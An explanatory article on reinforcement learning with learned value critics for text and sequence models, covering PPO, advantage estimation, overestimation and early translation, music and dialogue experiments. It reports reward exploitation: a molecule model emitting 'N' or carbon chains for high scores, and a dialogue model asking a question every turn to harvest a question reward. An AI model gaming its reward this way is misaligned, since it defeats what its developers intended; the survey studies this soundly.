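# Reinforcement learning with learned value estimates for text and other sequences: why training breaks down on long outputs

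## Text generation as a chain of decisions, and what a value estimate is

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule or a second model gives it a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers use it after ordinary training on text to make a language model's answers more helpful, or more often correct in mathematics and programming. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long answer can contain thousands of tokens, but the reward usually comes only once, after the last one.

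Many training methods fill that gap with a learned value estimate, which is a prediction, made at every token, of the reward still to come. Researchers have applied the idea to text and other sequences since 2015, starting with recurrent networks. It sometimes improves the outputs, but in other cases, especially when outputs are long, the model starts to repeat itself, write nonsense or cut its answers short. The explanations for these failures rely on a few ideas from reinforcement learning, most of which researchers first developed for games and robots.

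### The token-level decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward at each step. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard version for text. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old state with that token added to the end, so the transition is deterministic. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. The reward at that step is the finished answer's score. A cap on length ensures that every answer reaches this step.

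The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Text generation involves far more choices at each step than the classic test problems. The video games in Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offered between 4 and 18 actions, while the GPT-2 language model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Text is simpler in another respect, because the model's choice of token fully determines the next state while the model writes alone. If a user or a software tool replies in the middle of the task, the next state also depends on that reply.

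### Return, value and advantage

The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the output:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of more distant rewards. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), language-model training sets γ to 1 because it aims to improve the complete answer rather than individual tokens. The choice matters for long outputs because at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away would count for about 0.00004 of its size. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the return at every point in an answer equals the answer's final score.

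The state value, V(s), is the expected return from a partial output if the policy continues it. Where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, V is simply the probability that the policy will get the answer right from here. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return after adding one particular token. V is the average of Q over all possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage is the difference between them:

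$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose that at some point in a calculation the policy writes "6" with probability 0.8 and "8" with probability 0.2, and that it reaches a correct answer 75% of the time after "6" and 25% of the time after "8". Then V is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The advantage of "6" is 0.10 and the advantage of "8" is −0.40. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, because each one measures a token against the policy's own average at that point.

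All of these quantities are defined for a particular policy. When training changes the policy, the true values change too, so an estimate that was accurate before the change may no longer be.

### Two targets for a critic

Nobody can compute V exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible continuations to list. A critic, the network or part of a network that predicts values, has to learn to estimate it from samples. The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a value head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a prediction. At each position in the text, a critic for V outputs one number, while a critic for Q outputs one for every token in the vocabulary.

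The critic's training target can be the reward of the finished output, which is called the Monte Carlo target. The policy finishes the answer, the answer receives a reward R, and training moves the critic's estimate at every prefix towards R. If one continuation of a prefix scores 1 and another scores 0, training on both moves the estimate towards 0.5. The target is correct on average, but a single sample can be far from the mean.

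Bootstrapping uses the critic's own next prediction instead. The target for the prefix at step t is

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

so the estimate after 300 tokens moves towards the estimate after 301. This target varies less from sample to sample, since the luck of the remaining tokens drops out of it. In exchange it inherits whatever error the next estimate contains.

The final reward enters a bootstrapped target directly only at the last token, and its effect has to spread backwards from there. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a toy problem with three states in a row, a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end. After the first episode, only the last state has a value above zero. The middle state reaches 0.9 after the second episode, and the first state reaches 0.81 after the third. In a neural network, values spread less regularly because an update at one prefix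 also changes the predictions for similar prefixes. Early estimates still depend on later ones through a chain with as many links as there are tokens, and errors can build up along it. Researchers measured this problem directly in 2025.

Bootstrapping is also difficult because its target shifts whenever the critic changes. According to Murphy's book, the update looks like gradient descent on an error but does not follow the gradient of any fixed objective, and it can diverge with neural networks. Monte Carlo training avoids this danger because it is plain regression towards observed scores.

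### Q-learning: the policy comes from the values

Q-learning aims at the values of the best possible policy. Those values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which for text, where the next state s' is certain, reads

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the best token that could follow it. In text, the immediate reward is almost always zero, so the target for a token's estimate is usually just the highest estimate among the 50,000 or so possible next tokens. No token follows the last one, so its target is the reward alone.

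The algorithm uses the right-hand side of the equation as a training target. Given a recorded step (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), it computes the target from the current estimates and moves Q(s,a) towards it. There is no separate policy. The system picks the action with the highest Q, except for occasional random choices during training that keep it exploring. If the critic mistakenly gives a poor token the highest value, the system therefore writes that token. Taking the maximum makes such errors more likely, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that is too high, a bias called overestimation.

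Q-learning is appealing because it can be trained off-policy, on examples from an older version of the model, a different model, or people. This is possible because the target depends only on the best next action according to the current estimates, not on the action that was taken next in the data. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million steps of play and trained on random draws from them. This used each step many times and reduced the similarity between neighbouring examples.

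Training can become unstable when it combines neural networks, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the network as "chasing its own tail", because every update to the estimates also moves the targets.

A common remedy is a target network, a second copy of the network used only to compute the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a version in which the copy is updated to the current parameters after a set number of steps and stays fixed between updates. This gives the critic a stationary target between updates. The target is still an estimate, however, so the critic can learn wrong values even when training is more stable.

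### Actor-critic training: the values weight the updates

Actor-critic methods keep the policy (the actor) apart from the critic. The language model goes on choosing tokens by its own probabilities, and the advantages decide only how training changes those probabilities. For each token in a sampled answer, the update to the model's parameters θ is proportional to

$$\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

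The first factor, the estimated advantage, sets the sign and size of the step along the second factor, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more probable. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

A wrong value does less immediate harm here than in Q-learning because it doesn't change any token by itself. It has to push the policy in the same direction over many updates before the text visibly changes. Random errors largely cancel out, but a critic with a systematic error, such as overrating every early token, will move the policy a little further in the wrong direction with each batch.

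The standard actor-critic method for language models is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for simulated robots and video games. They wanted to make several updates from each batch of samples, and found that doing so naively often wrecked the policy. Applied to a language model, one round of PPO goes like this:

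1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each answer.
3. The critic predicts V at every token, and the trainer turns scores and predictions into an advantage for each token.
4. The trainer makes several passes over the batch, updating the policy with the advantages and moving the critic towards its own targets.
5. The trainer discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

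The limit on each round works through the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the policy in training and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token with a negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Taking the minimum keeps the full cost of any movement in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective with no limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far below the random policy.

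PPO is only nearly on-policy, because after the first pass over a batch, the policy in training is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Han and Hu describe two more sources of mismatch in current systems. Developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Many systems also generate and train at the same time, so some answers come from a policy that is several updates old.

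The ratio ρ corrects for the choice of token at each prefix, but the prefixes still come from the older policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an answer, and over long outputs even small deviations from 1 compound. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000, so a few answers can dominate a batch.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits one round. It does nothing to stop a thousand rounds from carrying the policy a long way, so most recipes add a cost for distance from a fixed point, the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward:

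$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so a trainer can apply the penalty token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the token-level reward this way and add the answer's score only at the last token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.1, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that token is about 0.14. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that many implementations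 subtract these penalties before they compute advantages. The critic then has to predict the penalties still to come as well as the final score.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the outputs, to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful, and to preserve coherence. In one of their tasks, the reward came from a classifier of positive reviews, and they expected that maximizing it without a constraint would produce incoherent text. Degenerate output therefore does not necessarily mean the critic is inaccurate, because a policy can drift into nonsense even with a perfect critic if nonsense earns a high reward.

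*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the penalty as ubiquitous in language-model training, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that got better results without it. The change in rewards is probably part of the explanation. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, so the policy needs less protection.

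### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO needs an advantage for every token, and the usual way to get one starts from the critic's one-step error, also called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward r is zero for every token before the last, so with γ = 1 the one-step error for those tokens is the change in the critic's prediction when the token is added. If the critic were exact, this change would be the token's true advantage, because the current state and the token determine the next state, so Q(s,a) equals r + γV(s'). With a real critic, the estimate's accuracy depends on the predictions before and after the token.

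Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the one-step errors from the current step to the end, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A three-token answer can illustrate the effect of λ. Suppose γ is 1, the critic's values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the final reward is 1. The one-step errors are then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

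| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| One-step error | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

At λ = 1 the first advantage is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5. The intermediate values cancel, so each advantage equals the observed return minus the critic's value at that point, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At λ = 0.5 the first advantage is 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the second is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.

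Training makes the second token more likely at λ = 1, leaves its probability unchanged at λ = 0.5 and makes it less likely at λ = 0. These results differ only because the critic's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after that token. The token may have been a mistake that the third token corrected, in which case λ = 0 correctly makes it less likely. Or 0.6 may have been a bad prediction, in which case λ = 0 makes a good token less likely. One sampled answer cannot show which is true, so choosing λ means deciding how much to trust the critic.

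At λ = 1, the critic hardly needs to be accurate. Its value at a point serves only as a baseline, subtracted from the return whichever token the policy picks there, so its effects on the updates cancel on average. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but does not bias them. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions for later points also enter the advantage, and they bias the updates because they do not cancel on average. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues treats this bias as worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise, but a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

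λ can also set the critic's training target, which is its current value estimate plus the advantage. In the example, the targets for the three prefixes are 1, 1 and 1 at λ = 1 (the Monte Carlo target), and 0.8, 0.8 and 1 at λ = 0.5. The policy and the critic can use different values of λ. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, give 0.95 as the usual value, inherited from work on robots and games. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, advise against low values for language models and set λ to 1 throughout.

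### What a perfect critic would add

Although λ = 1 is the safe setting and makes the least use of the critic, people use critics to help with credit assignment, which means working out which decisions led to the result. Suppose a policy solves a certain mathematics problem 70% of the time. In one attempt of 1,000 tokens, the chance of success stays at 70% through the first 599 tokens, token 600 is a wrong sign that cuts it to 5%, and the final answer is wrong. The reward of 0 contains no information about where the mistake is.

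A critic-free method compares the score with the average for other answers to the same problem, about 0.7, and gives all 1,000 tokens the same advantage of −0.7. Training therefore discourages the 599 good tokens as strongly as the wrong sign. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which an error follows correct early steps, to argue for better critics. With exact values and λ = 0, the good tokens would get an advantage of 0 and the wrong sign would get −0.65. The remaining −0.05 would fall on later tokens that removed the remaining chance of recovery.

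With exact values and λ = 1, the tokens after the slip are penalized only slightly, but the 599 before it still get an advantage of −0.7 each. This penalty averages out over many answers. From any of those early prefixes, seven continuations in ten succeed, which gives the last token of the prefix +0.3, and three in ten fail, which gives it −0.7, for an average of zero. The Monte Carlo advantage therefore converges to the same result, but it needs many more answers, and long answers take a lot of compute to generate.

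The shortcut works only if the critic is accurate enough to measure very small advantages. When the reward is 0 or 1, its variance is at most 0.25, and the squares of the true advantages along an answer add up, on average, to that variance. Over 1,000 tokens, the root-mean-square advantage is therefore at most about 0.016. A critic whose errors vary by 0.05 from one token to the next would still detect the sign error at token 600, but at λ = 0 the updates for most of the other 999 tokens would follow the critic's errors.

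## Recurrent models for translation, music and dialogue, 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers who trained text models with learned values mostly used recurrent neural networks, most commonly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). These networks read and write one token at a time and summarize everything so far in a fixed-size internal state. The text systems wrote single sentences of at most 30 to 50 words, so value errors had far fewer steps to build up than in today's models. Some systems still produced repetition and nonsense, and the experiments suggest that the causes were overestimated values and rewards that were easy to exploit.

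### A Q-network that edits a draft

Guo (2015), in *Generating Text with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues had built for Atari games and trained it to correct sentences. The task was to compress a sentence into a single vector and reconstruct the sentence from it. An LSTM wrote a first draft from the vector, and the Q-network edited the draft one word at a time, with twice as many steps as the sentence had words. The reward was based on BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The reward for an edit was +1 if it raised the draft's BLEU score, −1 if it lowered the score and 0 otherwise.

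On 1,000 training sentences, the average score was 0.494 with the Q-network and 0.425 with the LSTM alone, where 1 is a perfect copy. On 1,000 new sentences, the scores were 0.228 and 0.107, respectively.

This task was easier than ordinary text generation. At each position the Q-network could only insert the word that the LSTM ranked first, so it chose among at most 31 actions, one of which was to change nothing. It also got a reward after every edit. Guo froze the LSTM before Q-learning began, because the system was very hard to train when errors in the Q-values were its only training signal. Guo attributed the difficulty to the states, the candidate words and the value targets all changing at once.

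### A critic that reads the reference translation

A model that translates from left to right has to choose from its whole vocabulary at every step. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained such a model with a critic that predicted an action value for every word. In the smaller of their two translation datasets, the English vocabulary had 22,822 words. Their update direction for the actor was

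$$\sum_t \sum_a \hat{Q}(s_t, a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

where the inner sum covers the entire vocabulary. A single sampled translation therefore changes the probabilities of thousands of words that the actor did not write. The observed score does not appear in the formula, so the update is only as good as the critic. Bahdanau and colleagues needed several additions to make the critic good enough.

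The first was to give the critic the human reference translation as an input. BLEU compares the output with that reference, so a critic without it would have little basis for predicting which of many acceptable wordings will score well. The actor never receives the reference, and the critic is needed only during training. Work on reasoning models in 2026 again gave critics the correct answer.

The critic learned by bootstrapping towards the target

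$$r_t + \sum_{a} \pi'(a \mid s_{t+1})\, Q'(s_{t+1}, a)$$

which uses the policy's average over the next words, where Q-learning would use the maximum. Q′ is a target critic, a target network that follows the trained critic gradually instead of in periodic jumps. π′ is a delayed actor, a slow copy of the policy that also writes the training samples. Its purpose is to weaken a feedback loop, since the actor learns from the critic's values while the critic learns from the actor's outputs.

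A random actor produces translations that score almost zero, so the critic learns very little from them, and a random critic gives the actor useless updates. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore pre-trained both. They first trained the actor on reference translations, then froze it and trained the critic on its outputs, and only then trained the two together.

Rare words needed a separate remedy. The actor hardly ever samples them, so no observed score corrects their values, and the critic sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor considered very improbable. Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty to the critic's training objective:

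$$C_t = \sum_a \Big(\hat{Q}(s_t,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_b \hat{Q}(s_t,b)\Big)^2$$

Here |𝒜| is the size of the vocabulary. The penalty pulls all the values at one prefix towards their mean, and a word's value can stay away from the mean only if evidence from actual samples supports it.

Finally, they spread the reward over the sentence by scoring every prefix and rewarding each word with the change in score it caused. This way, the critic did not have to carry a single final reward back through the whole sentence.

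They removed or replaced some of these parts one at a time and recorded the best BLEU score on held-out German–English data in the first ten passes over the training set. BLEU scores run from 0 to 100.

| Change to the method | Validation BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.16 |
| No delayed actor | 22.88 |
| No word-by-word rewards | 22.61 |
| No penalty on the spread of values | 20.55 |
| Monte Carlo targets instead of bootstrapping | 16.36 |
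| No target critic | 8.14 |

Without the target critic, training failed. The paper's main text attributes this to the actor's update speed, but the scores in its appendix show that the critic's update speed was responsible. The exact speed mattered little, since a target critic that moved a tenth of the way towards the trained one at each update still reached 22.80. Bahdanau and colleagues also tried to do without a target critic by sending gradients through both sides of the equation. The critic's training error fell, but its values became very unreliable as a signal for the actor. A critic can have a low bootstrapping error and still predict the wrong values, because the error only measures whether its predictions agree with each other.

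The result for Monte Carlo targets seems to contradict the advice to set λ to 1 for language models, but the actor uses the critic differently in the two cases. In PPO with λ = 1, the update uses the observed return, and the critic only supplies a baseline. In this method, the actor learns only from the critic's values, so any noise the critic picks up from single sampled translations directly affects the actor's updates.

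Bahdanau and colleagues also tested the critic as a baseline for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights each word by the observed return minus the baseline. The table gives test scores when the model always picks its most probable next word. In the last row, both reinforcement learning methods also kept some supervised training.

| Translation task | Supervised training only | Critic's values drive the update | Critic as baseline |
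|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, first network | 19.33 | 21.66 | 22.24 |
| German–English, stronger network | 25.82 | 27.27 | 27.42 |
| English–French | 29.33 | 30.85 | 29.83 |

The German–English dataset had only about 153,000 sentence pairs, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noisier updates helped by preventing overfitting. On English–French, which had more than 12 million pairs, the full actor-critic method was clearly better. It also did better in three of four versions of a spelling-correction task with practically unlimited data. With enough data, then, a well-supported critic helped on sentences of up to 50 words. Much of the gain disappeared when the system searched over several candidate translations instead of taking the top word each time. On English–French, this search shrank the improvement over supervised training from 1.5 points to 0.4.

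The actor's probabilities tended to concentrate on single words until the gradient vanished and learning stopped. Continuing some supervised training helped, but Bahdanau and colleagues thought the issue needed more work.

Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, added entropy to the reward at every step. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over words. Their critic predicted future entropy along with future score. This was essential, since a version that rewarded only the current step's entropy did no better than the original algorithm (28.06 against 28.04).

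Dai and colleagues' best German–English score was 29.36, compared with 28.53 in the 2016 paper. Most of that gap came from differences between the systems other than the algorithm. When they ran the older algorithm nine times on their own network, it scored between 28.95 and 29.16, slightly but consistently below their method's scores of 29.26 to 29.36.

Their ablations confirmed that this kind of critic was fragile. Supervised training alone scored about 28.1 on the validation data, and the full method scored 29.41. Without a target network, the score fell to 27.44, below the supervised model. Without the penalty on the spread of values, training diverged in some runs at two of the four target-network update speeds they tried. An entropy bonus that was too large also made training diverge.

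### Melodies, molecules and a fixed copy of the original model

No formula captures what makes a melody good, whereas BLEU roughly measures translation quality as a whole. A music model that maximizes any simple reward will therefore probably lose qualities that the reward leaves out. To address this, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) keeps a fixed copy of the original model and rewards the new policy for notes to which the copy assigns high probability.

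They first trained an LSTM on melodies from 30,000 songs. At each step it chose among 38 actions, mostly notes. They then wrote a reward based on rules of composition, such as staying in key, repeating short motifs and not playing the same note too many times in a row. They compared three forms of Q-learning, each with a different target for the value of action a in state s. In the formulas, r is the reward from the rules, p is the original model's probability, and c sets the balance between them, with a smaller c giving the rules more weight.

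Q-learning with a log-probability reward has the target

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with an extra reward for probable notes. A note with probability 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 reduces it by 6.9. The best policy under this objective always picks the same note in a given situation, so Jaques and colleagues added variety afterwards by sampling notes according to their Q-values.

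Ψ-learning replaces the maximum with a "soft" maximum:

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s', a')}$$

For two actions with values 1 and −5, the soft maximum is 1.002, almost the same as the ordinary maximum. If both actions are worth 1, it is 1.69, and the extra 0.69 is an entropy bonus for having two equally good options. The policy is random by design and picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of Ψ. The full objective is the rule reward minus a KL penalty for distance from the original model.

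G-learning comes from Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. It moves the original model's probabilities out of the learned values and into the soft maximum:

$$\frac{r}{c} + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s')\, e^{G(s', a')}$$

The policy then multiplies p by the exponential of G. Since Ψ equals log p + G, both methods have the same solution when solved exactly, and any difference between their melodies comes from how well the networks learned.

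In the original LSTM's melodies, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. That share fell to 0.0% with Q-learning, 0.02% with Ψ-learning and 0.03% with G-learning. The share of notes in a motif rose from 5.9% to about 70–76%. G-learning did worse on several other rules, and 28.7% of its notes were out of key, compared with 0.6% for Ψ-learning. Listeners who compared pairs of melodies rated all three methods above the original model, and rated Q-learning and Ψ-learning above G-learning.

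In this case, value-based training stopped the repetition, but the conditions were favourable. The penalty for excessive repetition was large (−100) and immediate. Jaques and colleagues also set the discount to 0.5, so the weights on all present and future rewards add up to only 2, and a reward ten notes ahead counts for about a thousandth of its size. The critic therefore had to predict rewards only a few notes ahead. Melodies with a single highest note earned a reward of 3 at the end, yet the share of such melodies fell from 64.7% to 59.4% with Ψ-learning, 56.4% with Q-learning and 37.1% with G-learning. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the reward. The discount probably contributed too, since ten notes before the end that reward was worth only 0.003.

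As a control, they trained a model on the composition rules alone. It started from the same LSTM, but its average log-probability under the original model fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026 per note. The paper describes the policy as essentially random from the original model's point of view. The melodies still had some structure, because the model was learning to follow the rules. But the reward gave it almost no incentive to keep what the LSTM had learned from real songs, and the training overwrote it.

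A second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters in which C stands for carbon and N for nitrogen. The reward favoured valid strings with drug-like properties. The model learned to repeat the one-letter molecule "N", or to write long carbon chains such as "CCCCC", which got an unrealistically high score on one chemical measure. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for very short strings and long carbon runs. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the molecules became simpler, and an overall measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

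Better value estimates would not have prevented this, because "CCCCC" actually earned a high reward. The original model offered limited protection because carbon is very common in real molecules, so a string of carbon atoms is not especially improbable.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Inaccurate value estimates can produce bad text even when the reward is sound. Q-learning is especially vulnerable because its targets use the maximum of the estimated values of the next actions, which leads to overestimation. Fox and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

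Suppose that every possible next token has the same true value, and that the critic's estimate for each token is off by independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest one is not:

| Number of possible tokens | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 18 (the largest action set in the Atari games) | 1.8 |
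| 38 (the melody model) | 2.1 |
| 20,000 (a dialogue model) | 4.0 |

With 20,000 tokens, the maximum is about 4 standard deviations too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues simulated this kind of noise and also found that the bias grows with the number of actions. They proved that some upward bias remains even if the errors are not independent, as long as the true values are equal and the errors average to zero but are not all zero. The size of the bias depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is 0.89 for 18 actions and almost exactly 1 for 20,000, so a large vocabulary is dangerous mainly when a few estimates can be extremely wrong.

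The true values of words in a sentence are rarely equal, and estimation errors are less likely to rank a worse word above a clearly better one. This can still happen often when the vocabulary is large. Suppose one good word is worth more than every other word by 3 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 18 words to choose from, a worse word gets the highest estimate about one time in seven. With 20,000 words, this happens about five times in six, because there are many more worse words, each with a small chance of a large error.

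Bootstrapping then passes the error back, because the inflated maximum at one prefix becomes the target for the token before it, and that token's inflated value can enter the target for the token before that. If every step added a bias of 4, the excess without discounting would be 4 one step back, 8 two steps back and 40 ten steps back. With a discount of 0.5 it would never rise above 4, since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … adds up to 4. Real networks do not make new, independent errors at each step, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism, but they show why the melody model's short horizon also limited the effect of its critic's errors.

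Overestimation does harm only when it is uneven across tokens, because only then can it change their ranking. In Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate its value, so an error in the first network no longer automatically inflates the training target. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy. The target network is an older copy of the first network, so the two can share errors.

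### Stored data never correct the error

When a system collects its own data, overestimation partly corrects itself. The system tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than predicted and lowers its estimate. Training on a fixed set of recorded examples removes this correction, because the system cannot try the action.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) demonstrated the effect on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of an actor-critic system at the same time on the same data, but only one copy controlled the robot. The other copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the controlling copy stayed stable. Training on recordings of an expert did not solve the problem. The system soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, because the data contained nothing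 to correct their high value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error.

The gaps in the data are much larger for text. At most points in a stored conversation, the data contain only one of 20,000 possible next tokens. The critic has to estimate the values of the other 19,999 from similar contexts, and taking the maximum selects the most optimistic estimate. Overestimation can also occur without a maximum. The critic of Bahdanau and colleagues averaged over the policy's choices and still overestimated the values of words that the actor rarely sampled.

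A KL penalty limits both the errors and their influence. In the example with 20,000 equally good tokens, the soft maximum in G-learning's target is about 0.5 too high, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary maximum. The 0.5 figure assumes that the original model assigns every token the same probability. Halving the penalty doubles the excess to about 1.

A real language model helps more, because it already gives implausible words very low probabilities. If a word has a probability of one in a million, its estimate must be 13.8 units higher than that of a near-certain word before the two count equally in the soft maximum. The language model also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the critic has data for. However, a large enough error in the estimate can still outweigh any fixed penalty.

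### Learning dialogue from stored conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tested these ideas on chatbots. People had chatted online with more than 40 dialogue models, which gave 14,232 stored pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The new models started from a pre-trained recurrent model with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, then learned only from these records. Their replies could have at most 30 tokens.

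The reward combined seven measures. Five depended on the user: positive sentiment, improvement in sentiment, laughter, the number of words in the user's reply and the length of the conversation. The sixth measured how similar in meaning the bot's reply was to the user's message. The seventh, which made up about 16% of the total weight, rewarded questions, with 0.5 for a question word such as "where" and 0.5 for a question mark.

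Ninety paid raters then talked to the trained models for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The margins of error were about 0.3 to 0.4 for quality and 0.3 to 0.5 for fluency.

| Method | Quality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.64 | 1.87 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic targets | 1.85 | 2.46 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 |
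| Ψ-learning with a KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 |
| Ψ-learning with a KL penalty and an averaged reference model | 2.60 | 3.47 |

Within about 1,000 training updates, the plain Q-learning model was asking a question in every turn and filling the 30-token limit each time. It asked questions such as "where did you say to me?" and gave nearly the same reply to a greeting and to a thank-you. The models with a KL penalty wrote plausible sentences and became noticeably more polite and cheerful. As a group, they received significantly higher total ratings than the methods without the penalty.

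The pessimistic targets were meant to reduce overestimation directly. Double Q-learning works best with two independent critics, but these were hard to obtain because Jaques and colleagues started every network from the same pre-trained model. They instead ran the target network several times with different parts randomly switched off and used the lowest estimate. This barely changed the ratings, perhaps because all the runs shared the same errors about untried words, or because overestimation was not the main problem.

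Batch-constrained Q-learning did worst, although Fujimoto and colleagues had designed it for stored data. In the dialogue version, the original language model proposed several words and the critic picked the one it valued most highly. But nothing stopped the critic from drifting, and as it did, its values for ordinary language became unrealistic, so it chose badly among the sensible words the model proposed. On Atari games, by contrast, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that a discrete version of the method outperformed every earlier algorithm it tested on stored data. A fix for extrapolation error that works with a few joystick actions may fail with 20,000 words.

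### Wrong values or a bad reward

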